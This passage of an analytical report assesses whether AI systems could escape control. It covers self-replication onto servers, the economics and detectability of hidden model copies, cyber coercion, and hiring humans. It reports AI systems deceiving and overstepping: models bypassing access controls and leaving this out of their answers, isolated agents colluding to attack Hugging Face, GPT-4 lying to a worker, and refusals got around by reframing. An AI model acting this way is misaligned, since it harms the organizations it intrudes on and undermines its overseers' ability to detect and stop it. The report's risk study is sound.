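| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Breaking in was easier for the Claude models than getting a copy running. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 attempts but got a copy running in only two, which fits AISI's finding that models struggled with the later stages in 2025. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, had mostly overcome that difficulty. The results are less alarming for some models because they often refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B declined 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 declined 46 of 82, but Air and colleagues found that framing the task differently could get around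 Qwen's refusals.

Some copies then made further copies. In one run, after a single instruction and with no further human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, it was running in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. In a larger set of trials, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of its attempts at a second jump and 6 percent at a third.

The targets were easy. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the defenses of a normal company network, and the agent had the server's address from the start. Each also had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such servers by itself, and they consider finding them the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory. Real defenses sometimes fail against AI agents, as in the July 2026 break-in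 at the AI company Hugging Face, but an agent that gets into a network still has more to do before it has a lasting copy there.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. Their review covers systems up to mid-2025, before the jump that Air and colleagues measured. The rating grades the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. No study in their review achieved high realism, and for the most dangerous abilities perhaps none responsibly can, since testing how long a self-copying program survives on the internet would require releasing one.

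AI companies now give less weight to autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI tracked it as a risk that could hold up a release. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has since dropped it from those thresholds and OpenAI has moved it to a research category.

### Paying the rent

A population of copies on rented servers has to earn more than it spends. Air and colleagues put the price of running Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour in spring 2026, and of running Qwen3.6-27B on one A100, an older chip, at $1 to $2. The strongest open-weight models are bigger, and one that needed eight H100s would cost $20 to $32 an hour at the same rates.

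Take 100 servers with two H100s each, and make these assumptions:

- Each server rents for $6.50 an hour, the middle of the range, or $4,745 for a month of 730 hours.
- A fifth of the income goes to fees, customers who don't pay, and people who lend their names to accounts.
- Cloud companies find and close a quarter of the servers each month.
- Opening a new server costs $2,000 in deposits, idle time and payments to middlemen.
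- The population spends its whole surplus on new servers.

Only the rent comes from published prices. The other figures are guesses to show how the budget works.

| Income per server-hour | Monthly income per server, after the lost fifth | Surplus over rent | 100 servers after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $4,088 | −$657 | Fewer, even if nobody finds any |
| $9 | $5,256 | $511 | About 100 |
| $12 | $7,008 | $2,263 | About 190 |
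| $15 | $8,760 | $4,015 | About 275 |

The population dies out if each server earns $7 an hour and nearly doubles every month if each earns $12, so small changes in price or in the rate of closures can determine whether it survives. A server can work on many jobs at once, and these figures are its total hourly income from all of them.

Which row is realistic depends on what customers think they are buying. In the first row, they know they are paying for a model's output. Because anyone can rent the same server and run the same open-weight model, these customers will pay little more than the rent, and a hidden population with extra costs will lose to an honest company without those costs. A copy that passes for a human freelancer can charge closer to a human's price, as long as its work is good and nobody finds out. Fraud could bring in more, but it would give the police and the banks a reason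 to look for the servers.

A fast-growing operation would also run out of customers. At the rate in the last row, 100 servers would become about 16,000 in five months, and customers would have to pay about $175 million a month.

Cheaper hardware wouldn't change this much. The smaller Qwen model costs a fifth as much to run, but competitors can run it at that cost too, so the price of its work would fall accordingly. A hidden population does better if it has a skill that honest competitors lack or refuse to sell. A stolen frontier model could have such a skill for a few months, until open-weight models caught up.

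### Taking machines and staying unnoticed

Stolen machines cost no rent, so the number a population of AI copies holds depends on how fast it finds new machines and how fast their owners remove it. A copy that succeeded as often as Qwen3.5-122B did on the second and third jumps would have to attack 11 to 17 suitable servers before being removed just to replace itself. Opus 4.6's much higher success rate would help only with the first generation, because it installed copies of Qwen, which would attack with Qwen's skill.

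Speed favors the copies, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. The comparison probably overstates the copies' advantage, because the 10 days cover intrusions of every kind, many of which use hardly any of the victim's resources. A large model occupies processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars, and their owner usually bought them for a purpose and will notice when they are busy with something else.

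The copying also leaves traces. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and transferring them to an unfamiliar address and then using the processors heavily should attract attention on most networks. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy processors are routine wherever people work with AI. A copy is therefore hardest to notice where suitable machines are most common, although people there are also the most likely to recognize it.

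Renting servers avoids the need to break into them but leaves a paper trail. A cloud company can see who pays, how much computing power the customer uses and where the traffic goes, though usually not what the customer's model is doing. A few rented servers are hard to pick out among those of thousands of customers. But a population of models large enough to matter politically needs many accounts, payments and people willing to lend their names, and each gives someone another chance to notice a pattern. Even if the population went undetected, it would run on far fewer processors than the AI companies could use to search for it.

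### What keeps the hardware running

A hidden copy on a rented server doesn't have to repair anything because the rent covers maintenance, but someone still has to do that work. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Need | Who meets it now | How soon a failure stops the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station crews, grid operators, fuel suppliers | At once, or within days where there are backup generators |
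| Cooling | Data-center technicians, water utilities | Minutes |
| Repair | Technicians, parts makers, couriers | Days to months, one machine after another |
| Replacement chips | Chip plants, mostly in Taiwan, and the makers of their equipment | Years |

Large clusters break often. Meta reported in 2024 that hardware faults and other problems unexpectedly interrupted Llama 3 training on a cluster of 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, with hardware causing most of the interruptions. Copies of a model running on separate servers would cope better, since a failed chip would stop only one of them, but without repairs their number would still fall every month.

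A 2025 RAND Corporation study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the study, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist presents extinction as harder to cause than science fiction suggests.

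The maintenance requirement is a strong objection to extinction as a near-term plan, since an AI that killed the technicians would soon stop running. It is a much weaker objection to an AI seeking leverage, which needs the technicians to come to work as usual. They will, because they also maintain other customers' machines in the same building, and they make repairs without asking which customers the hardware serves.

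Cotra's strict version of self-sufficiency, in which AI systems could keep multiplying after every human had died, would remove even this dependence. She points out in Planned Obsolescence that this self-sufficiency takes more than ability. AI systems might be able to run a power station long before anyone let them, and if people were still running the stations when everyone died, the systems might not build the robots they needed before the power failed. She expects regulation, culture and physical obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the ability exists, because chip makers and AI companies want to automate their own production and face little regulation.

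After such a catastrophe, the systems might at first be able to grow in number without factories. Cotra suggests that they could run more copies on the same hardware by making their programs more efficient or by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. These gains would eventually run out.

In a later essay, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes stages on the way to this point. She observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. A combine harvester, for example, greatly increases a farm's yield but harvests nothing by itself. A sector reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines alone can first produce something in it, however badly, and "parity" when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing all the people. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps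 a couple of years after that, with the production of AI, from chip plants to power stations, following later.

The robots that did this work would need upkeep too. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He also suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there partly to fix machines that break down at night.

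### Finding the copies, and wanting to stop them

AI systems' dependence on compute gives people power over them only if people can shut that compute off. Cutting the electricity to a whole region would stop the copies running there, but it would also cut power to hospitals. A less damaging shutdown requires knowing which machines to stop. Air and colleagues argue that once agents have spread across many networks, there is no single off switch, because defenders must disable every copy. A surviving copy could start spreading again, although by then the defenders would know what to look for.

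A cloud company that receives a warning about a customer also has to decide whether to believe it. Its contracts usually let it suspend an account for abuse, but it won't want to cut off a paying business on a rumor, and the person named on the account may insist that nothing is wrong. This hesitation protects the copies for some days or weeks. They are protected for longer only if the government of the company's country doesn't care, or if the company earns enough from them that it chooses not to investigate.

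Owners are likely to hesitate most over shutting down an AI system that they installed themselves. Suppose a bank's fraud checks and customer service run on a model that has begun to behave suspiciously. The bank knows where the model is and has the right to switch it off, but doing so would stop much of the business, and the evidence might be ambiguous. Cotra's "parity" helps explain this hesitation, though she doesn't apply it to shutdowns. It is the point past which a sector would lose more by removing its AI systems than by dismissing all its people. By her estimates, AI research would reach parity before AI systems could produce their own chips and power. That research happens inside the companies best placed to notice a misaligned model.

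A reluctant owner can still go back to an older model or buy another company's, and the bank might be running normally again within days. This works only if the bank has a replacement that nobody suspects and staff who remember how to install it. If the same fault was found in every recent model from that developer, or if the suspect model had written most of the bank's software, the bank would have to choose between a long outage and continuing to use a system it no longer trusted.

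## Compromised systems: from intrusion to damage to concessions

An intruder can do more with a compromised machine than run copies of a model on it. The machine may hold records that a hospital needs, or it may control a pump. An AI system that could stop the pump and credibly threaten to stop it again might get people to do what it wants without hiring them or winning them over.

To get that far, the intruder has to turn access into disruption, so that computers stop working, then turn disruption into physical damage, and then use the damage, or the threat of more, to make somebody give in. States and criminals have attempted these steps for about twenty years, and each has proved harder than the one before.

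### From access to disruption

An intruder with full control of a computer can erase or scramble everything on it, so causing disruption is usually easy. How long the disruption lasts depends mainly on how well the victim has prepared. In May 2014, hackers disabled computers at Ukraine's election commission four days before a presidential vote. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 study of five Russian operations against Ukraine, found that the hackers had overlooked the commission's backups. Staff restored the system within about 20 hours, and the election went ahead.

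NotPetya, a data-destroying program that spread by itself, was the most disruptive of the five operations. Sandworm, a hacking group that researchers attribute to Russian military intelligence, released it in June 2017 after about six months of work. One expert whom Maschmeyer interviewed estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone. It also reached organizations in 65 countries and cut Ukraine's GDP for the year by about 0.5 percent. The ransom demand it displayed was a deception, because no key existed that could restore the data.

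Disruption also uses up the access that made it possible. An intruder can quietly run a model on a company's server until somebody checks, but wiping the server alerts its owner.

### From disruption to physical damage

To damage equipment, an intruder normally has to reach the operational technology that runs it and know what to do there. Office networks resemble one another because most companies buy the same software, but industrial plants are much less alike. Even two waterworks may have different pumps, wiring and control programs, so a command that floods a basement at one may do nothing at the other. Engineers also install devices that shut equipment down when pressure or current leaves its normal range, and operators can often run the plant by hand.

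Sandworm's first attack on Ukraine's power grid shows how long it can take to acquire this knowledge. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers got into the power companies' office networks in May 2014. They needed another five months to reach the control systems and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. In December 2015 they cut power to 230,000 people, less than 1 percent of the population. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

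The table compares this attack with three other well-known cases.

| Case | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | About 5 years | Broke roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Months, while enrichment continued |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | 31 months, including the 19 above | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes |
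| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | About a week inside the office network | The company shut down its own fuel pipeline | 5 days to restart, several more to return to normal |

Stuxnet is the clearest case of a cyberattack destroying machinery. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which both have large intelligence services, and its builders designed it for the specific arrangement of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Other confirmed cases of physical destruction are rare. In the best known, Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that intruders had heavily damaged a blast furnace at a German steelworks.

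Sandworm tried to do lasting damage in 2016 and failed. Its software could in theory have switched off the relays that protect a substation's machinery from lasting damage, but the hackers had misunderstood how the control network handled addresses, so the machines could not process some of the commands. The outage began just before midnight on a Saturday, and the staff, who had learned from the attack a year earlier, ended it much faster.

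Preparation can be shorter than these figures suggest. The security company Mandiant reported that Sandworm caused another outage in October 2022 and may have needed only two months to develop the part of the attack aimed at the control system. The attack coincided with Russian missile strikes on the grid, and the missiles did far more damage.

The Colonial Pipeline attack was unusual because the intruders did not need to understand pipelines. A criminal group called DarkSide locked computers on the company's office network. Employees then stopped the pipeline, which supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, because they did not know how far the intruders had got. Drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. An AI system with no knowledge of a plant could cause similar disruption by frightening the plant's owner. But the owner also decides when to restart, and Colonial restarted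 as soon as it was satisfied that the pipeline was safe.

### AI systems and industrial equipment

AISI measures attack skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such equipment.

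A month later, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The same version completed a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3.

The results show that a model can carry an attack from an office network through to industrial controls without human help, at least in a simulation. They are much weaker evidence about a working plant, because the model starts with access to an undefended network. The simulation also has one fixed design, while real plants are difficult because each is different. If ordinary networking was what stopped the model in April, the simulated controls may be easier to work out than those of a plant that engineers have been modifying for forty years.

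There is one confirmed case from 2026 in which an intruder used AI against real equipment of this kind. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody broke into several Mexican government organizations with the help of Claude and GPT models. *AI in the Breach* (2026), by the industrial security company Dragos, examines the part of this campaign that hit a municipal water and drainage utility. The AI identified an interface to the utility's control equipment as a valuable target, although the intruder had not asked it to look for one. It then tried to get in and failed, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

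The AI recognized industrial equipment without prompting, something many human intruders would have needed some study to do. Because it never got past the login, nobody knows whether it could have worked out how to damage anything. The outcome fits the older pattern, in which intruders breach the office network but not the plant.

### From damage to a concession

Even an intruder who can do real damage wins a concession only if the victim decides that giving in is better than making repairs and improving its defenses. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke argues that cyberwar by itself "can achieve neither conquest nor, in most cases, coercion". He reasons that the harm is usually temporary. The victim of a blackout, for example, restores power and then looks for the attacker. To collect a concession, the attacker also has to identify itself so that the victim knows whom to obey, and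 this invites retaliation. Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks mainly to help states that already have armies.

Unlike a state, an AI system has no cities to bomb, so it has less to fear from retaliation, though people can seize its servers. It also has no army to follow up an attack while the victim is confused.

The need for secrecy also makes threats hard to prove, because the best proof is to show the victim what you have broken into, which tells them what to fix. Stuxnet worked because Iran's engineers did not know why their centrifuges kept failing, so openly threatening Iran with it would have ruined it. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that such attacks are so complex that they favor strong states over weak ones, contrary to common belief. He also finds that Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment only slightly. Iran accepted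 limits on its nuclear program in 2015, after years of economic sanctions and negotiation.

The most cited count of concessions comes from *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. The book covers 192 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. It classifies each by purpose, such as disruption, espionage or serious damage, and records whether the target then changed its behavior as the attacker wanted. About 6 percent of the operations won a concession, usually alongside diplomatic, economic or military pressure.

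That figure probably understates what a determined extortionist could achieve. Many of the operations were espionage and involved no demand, and some governments may have conceded in secret. But a government that concedes under both sanctions and hacking may be responding to the sanctions. All of the attackers were also states, which have other ways to apply pressure, so we can't tell from the data how often an attacker without them would succeed.

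Maschmeyer offers an explanation for the low yield. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, meaning that the attacker secretly gets into a system and turns it against its owner. Subversion is cheap because it uses the victim's own equipment, but staying hidden and learning an unfamiliar system takes effort. He argues that this effort creates a "subversive trilemma" between three qualities:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
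- Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the system and the effects. Early discovery, a failed attack, a quick repair and damage to bystanders all indicate poor control.

An attacker who increases the speed, damage or control of an operation tends to lose some of the other two. NotPetya was quick to build and did enormous damage, but Sandworm could not control it. It hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, and led to American sanctions and indictments. Sandworm spent twelve months developing BadRabbit, a more controlled program released in October 2017, but it reached only about 200 targets and achieved nothing that Maschmeyer could measure. Ukraine continued to move toward the European Union throughout.

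Maschmeyer studied only five operations, all in one conflict, and Sandworm carried out four of them. Russia never acknowledged any of the five or attached a clear demand to them, so he had to infer what it wanted. His cases are good evidence that damage alone does not make a government concede, but weaker evidence about damage that comes with stated demands, which an AI system seeking a concession would presumably make.

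Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. If he is right, cyber operations would be less effective for an AI system with an important and urgent goal, such as stopping its developer from shutting it down next week.

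Coercion would be difficult even if hackers could do as much damage as they liked. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed much of Ukraine's generating capacity and caused far longer blackouts than any Sandworm caused, but Ukraine has not surrendered. Hacking may be even less suited to coercion, because the public often can't see it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, politicians can hide the fallout of a secret cyber operation for a while and so avoid pressure to respond. Hiding it can also spare them pressure to give in.

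### Why ransomware gets paid

Criminals who lock or steal data extract concessions every week. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Coveware, which negotiates on behalf of victims, says the share of its cases that ended in payment fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Even the lower figure is almost four times the share of state operations that won a concession. The two groups are not closely comparable, though, because companies that call a negotiator are already considering payment.

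Colonial Pipeline paid DarkSide about $4.4 million within a day or so. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that he had made the decision himself. He needed no vote or new law, and the company could not reverse the payment, although the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin a month later. A government that changes a policy under threat has to persuade officials and voters to accept the change, and it can reverse the change when the danger has passed. Whoever extorts a policy therefore has to maintain the threat for as long as the policy matters to them.

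Ransomware gangs also have something to sell, because a key that unlocks the files saves the victim weeks of work. They can choose among thousands of companies and need only some of them to pay, whereas a state that wants Ukraine to abandon the European Union needs Ukraine itself to give in.

Ransomware gangs do much worse outside this business. In April 2022 the Conti gang disabled computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry. It demanded $10 million, later $20 million, and urged Costa Ricans to bring down their government if it did not pay. The government refused and declared a state of emergency. The tax system was down for about two months, but the president stayed in office.

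In 2014, hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea came closer to dictating behavior. They broke into Sony Pictures, demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and threatened violence against cinemas. Sony canceled the release, but after heavy public criticism it reversed the decision about a week later and released the film online and in a few hundred cinemas. The threat of violence had probably done more than the hack to make Sony cancel.

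A gang can also extract only a small amount compared with the damage it does. Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills, paid a ransom of about $22 million after an attack in February 2024. Its parent company put the cost of the attack that year at about $3.1 billion, about 140 times the ransom. The gang's leaders then reportedly cheated the partner who still held the stolen data. Another group demanded a second payment for the data, and cases like this give later victims a reason not to pay.

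An AI system could probably run a ransomware business with little physical competence. But it would gain cryptocurrency, and as with any other digital fortune, it would have to keep the money from being traced, exchange it and put it to use. Turning the cryptocurrency into physical or political power would be harder than extorting it.

### How long the intruders stayed

In 2026, AI systems broke into real organizations without anyone telling them to. These cases provide some evidence of how long such access lasts and what ends it.

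The largest was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July. It was carried out by OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

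The agents got into Hugging Face's systems but stayed for days at most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* credits Hugging Face with fending off the attack, though with real effort. According to the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the company's defenders wanted help from leading closed models, did not get it, and turned to an open-weight model called GLM 5.2. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, the only organization that could switch the agents off, did not work out until 20 July, about a week after the attack, that they were probably its own. It then moved to contain them.

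OpenAI's October disclosures concern smaller intrusions that went unnoticed for longer. On 17 June, a model in training was asked to fetch one year of hospital-bed statistics from a government website. When the site blocked the request, the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data (Infobae, 2026). It also obtained more than 1,000 account records with email addresses. Its final answer did not mention how it got the statistics.

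Another model needed a few publicly available figures from an international research organization. It got into the organization's internal systems, downloaded 1,489 user records and changed a setting in a search service. In a second test, it took five private tables with 147,451 rows, although the task required only five numbers. It kept using its access after researchers reset the configuration. OpenAI discovered both cases on 13 August, about two months after they happened, when it reran its monitoring system on old training records. The company's test-wallet incident, from the same month, went unnoticed for even longer.

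These models had data and working access to other people's systems. The access probably stopped mattering when each task ended, because the models had obtained the statistics they were looking for. But the organizations' passwords and keys may have kept working until someone changed them, so a system with longer-term aims could perhaps have returned. The two-month delay is evidence that an intrusion can go unnoticed when nothing breaks, but not that anyone could have kept the access after OpenAI or the organizations discovered the intrusion.

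Like OpenAI, AISI has lost track of its agents, although its staff specialize in this danger. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* describes an AISI research system that engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity directed at real people over the internet.

Human intruders have stayed far longer. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. It did so by barely using that access. Access gives an intruder leverage only if the victim knows about the threat, and the victim can then start to remove the intruder. An intruder might therefore turn hidden access into leverage later, but would have to act quickly and could perhaps do it only once.

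### Many attacks at once

Most of this evidence comes from human teams, and some of their limits may not apply to AI systems. Sandworm spent fourteen months learning one set of control systems partly because few people can do such work. A thousand copies of a capable model could study a thousand plants at the same time and wait until some of the attacks were ready, so no single operation would need to be fast.

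The attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of a long run on one of its ranges at about $46 with GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $460,000. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these ranges as the best closed models had seven months earlier.

Models' hacking skill is also improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then beat that trend. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's new model had solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but had failed against fully hardened targets.

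Maschmeyer allows that an operation may escape the trilemma when the hackers are exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. With enough attempts, such luck would become likely. If one operation in 200 went that well, 1,000 independent operations would include about five successes, and the chance of none would be below 1 percent.

However, the operations would not be independent. If each had a 1 percent chance of being discovered every month, defenders would find about 114 of the 1,000 within a year. They could then warn the other targets, and one software update might close the same weakness at hundreds of plants. Both percentages are guesses, and a warning helps only people who act on it. All the affected Ukrainian power companies had discovered the intruders months before the 2015 blackout, and none did anything about it.

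A larger attack would probably differ most in how hard it was to recover from. The 2015 attack disconnected about 30 substations, few enough for staff to restore them by hand in an evening. If thousands of sites went down at once, repair crews and spare parts would run short. Scale would also make a threat easier to prove, since an attacker with access to many plants could reveal its access to one, lose it and still threaten the rest. An AI system would have to be careful with such a threat, because a long blackout would also stop its own copies in the region.

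The case for scale follows an earlier argument by Lucas Kello, who claimed in the 2010s that cyber weapons would overturn the balance between states. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Lindsay and Kello, Lindsay accused him of technological determinism, the assumption that a new tool determines how people will use it and who will win. The revolution Kello predicted has been slow to arrive. But the tools of that period needed skilled people to aim them, and AI systems increasingly do not, so the delay is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about another generation of the same tools.

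AI systems might even loosen the trilemma. NotPetya spread blindly because it was a simple program, whereas a copy of a capable model can examine the network it has reached and decide whether to go on. That could give an attacker both reach and control if the copies followed instructions, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following theirs. Extortion depends on the attacker's ability to stop, so a government would have little reason to make a deal with one of 1,000 copies if it doubted that the deal would restrain the rest.

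## Hiring people for single tasks

A program that cannot frighten people into acting can offer to pay them. Single errands are the simplest to arrange, since they require no staff, premises or lasting relationship. A program may not need a body if it can pay people to run enough errands for it.

### The TaskRabbit test

In early 2023, researchers tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could hire a person online. OpenAI published a short summary, and much of the press described the model as carrying out its own plan. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had deceived a real human "to get what it wanted done".

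The researchers worked for ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Their account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes how much of the work they did themselves. They wanted the model to hire someone through Taskrabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker was to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

| Part of the test | Who did it |
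|---|---|
| Deciding to hire a person, and for what | Researchers |
| Supplying the Taskrabbit account, a false name and a card with $250 on it | Researchers |
| Writing the job description, offering $20 and choosing the worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicking and typing on the website | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Thinking of asking the worker for more help when the login failed | A researcher |
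| Claiming to have a vision impairment | GPT-4 |

The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that idea with the suggestion that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved the first puzzle from a screenshot. When a second one arrived, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4's recorded reasoning was that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The researchers had given it a false name to use, but nobody had told it to tell that particular lie.

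The model then gave the worker five stars and a tip before trying the second solution. By that time the puzzle had expired, and the researchers ended the test. The model had spent about $30 and never got into the account.

The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could write a job advertisement, deal politely with a worker and invent a plausible lie when challenged. It is no evidence that the model had a plan of its own, and it shows that the model could not yet do the job alone. Today's agents can operate a website without a person clicking for them. A better model would be less likely to pay before checking the result, but checking is harder when the result is not on a screen.

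### How RentAHuman works

GPT-4 had to pose as a person to hire one, but RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, invites software to hire people openly. Its founders are the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), Liteplo built the site in a day and a half with AI's help.

A developer connects an AI agent to the site. The agent can then search profiles by location, skill and hourly rate and message someone, or post a task and wait for people to apply. Once it has chosen someone, the site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can take the money during the work. The worker does the task and sends proof, typically a photo with a time or location attached. The agent reviews the proof and releases the payment.

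Software could already buy human labor in 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, where programs can post small online tasks. RentAHuman adds physical errands and presents AI agents as the customers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that hires people gains every physical capability they have, such as driving cars and moving objects. But the agent gains only what each person agrees to do, and only for as long as the errand lasts.

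The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists modest early tasks: holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it ($100), providing photos of things an AI might find fascinating or confusing ($5), and collecting a registered package from a post office.

### The first measurement

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 task listings that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. They had been posted over about two weeks. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Although the site advertises physical errands, workers could do nearly 92 percent of the tasks remotely.

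Ninety-nine listings, or 32.7 percent, came through programming interfaces, which let software use the site without opening its web pages. This doesn't prove that an autonomous AI posted them, because a person can write a script that posts tasks or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar have stronger evidence of automation than of autonomy. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that always points back to the sender's own computer. No worker could have delivered results that way, so this looks like a program's mistake that nobody had checked.

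The true share of automated listings may have been higher, because a program that uses an ordinary web browser looks like a human customer. The share that came through the programming interfaces also fell, to 24.3 percent of new listings after the first week. Workers had no good way to tell who was hiring them, since the site labeled all 99 of these posters as human.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six classes of abuse.

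| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: checking places, facts or people | 12 | $10 |
| Fraudulent creation of accounts | 8 | $13 |
| Manipulation of social media | 5 | $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 |

Some of these tasks are plainly harmful, such as taking another person's place in job interviews for $60 an hour. Others are harmful only if one assumes a bad purpose. The tasks classed as reconnaissance include one request to photograph a glacier and several to call a public library and ask its opening hours. Asking about opening hours could help someone plan a burglary, but most people who ask want to visit.

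Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, based on keywords and thresholds, and applied them to the 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of them abuse and one a false positive. (The paper's counts of abuse do not match, since its six classes contain only 35 listings.) The test was easy because they wrote the rules after reading and labeling the same listings, and did not count obvious spam as a false positive. They concede that a sophisticated poster could avoid the rules. But the posters in February made no such effort, and the site apparently did not try to stop them, since a request for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up until it closed.

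The paper's figures for completed hires also disagree. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing can seek hundreds of workers. The text reports that 295 places were filled, or 2.4 percent, while a table gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent, or about 96 places. The text gives 50,953 applications and the table 29,953. Depending on the figures used, there were between 100 and 530 applications for every filled place. About two-thirds of the 295 hires came from nine listings, mostly for social-media campaigns, so even fewer people were hired for physical errands.

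Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were collecting work from applicants without hiring or paying them. One of them tested this by applying for a task, following an Instagram page as instructed, and sending a screenshot. The client neither accepted the application nor paid. This is a single case, and a listing would show the same record if the client had closed it because they no longer wanted the work.

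### Workers' experience and later figures

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire on the site for two days and earned nothing. No agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he applied for tasks himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. He hesitated, and it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Becher reports that Rogers came to think human founders were closely managing some of these supposedly autonomous agents to promote their companies.

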